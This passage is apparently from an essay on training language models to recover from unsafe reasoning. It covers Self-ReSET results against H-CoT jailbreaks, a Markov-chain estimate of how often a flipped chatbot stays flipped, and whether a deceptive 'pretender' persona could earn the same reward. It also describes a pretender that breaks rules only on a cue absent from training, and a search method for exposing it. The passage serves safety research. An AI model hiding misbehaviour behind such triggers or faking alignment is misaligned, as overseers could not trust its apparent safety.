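| H-CoT, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0% | 1% | 11% | 37% |

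Self-ReSET did best in every row, with little or no loss in mathematical ability. The H-CoT results are closer to a test of recovery because the model starts from reasoning that has already gone wrong. Neither model ever recovered before training. Training on only 3,000 prompts made recovery possible, though most answers remained unsafe. Tests of the two untrained models alone might have suggested that the unsafe state was absorbing.

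This training raises the probability of a good act after a bad one, which Nardo's argument took to be negligible. Zhang and colleagues say their method reinforces that transition. The effect on a long conversation could be large. If a chatbot has a one-in-a-thousand chance of flipping on each turn and the same chance of returning, it will be flipped for half its turns in the long run. If training raises the chance of returning to one in four, that share falls to 0.4 per cent. However, the experiments measured recovery within a single answer, and recovery between turns may be easier or harder.

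The training leads the model to give weight to an assistant character who sometimes starts badly and then stops. A bad beginning is then weaker evidence for the opposite character, because this assistant produces bad beginnings too. The model now predicts a higher slip rate ε for the rule-follower, although the finished answers are safer.

Nardo could correctly reply that the reward depends only on the final answer, so a pretender who slips and then resumes pretending would also earn it. If the pretence were perfect, the pretender would keep whatever weight the slip had given it. The training shows that models can learn to return to good behaviour, but not whether the assistant or a pretender is producing that behaviour.

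A pretender might also break the rules only in response to a cue that never appears in training. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proposes a partial remedy of searching for the partly written answers that the model is most likely to continue harmfully, and training it to refuse from there. This could expose some pretenders that ordinary training misses, if the search finds the text that triggers them.
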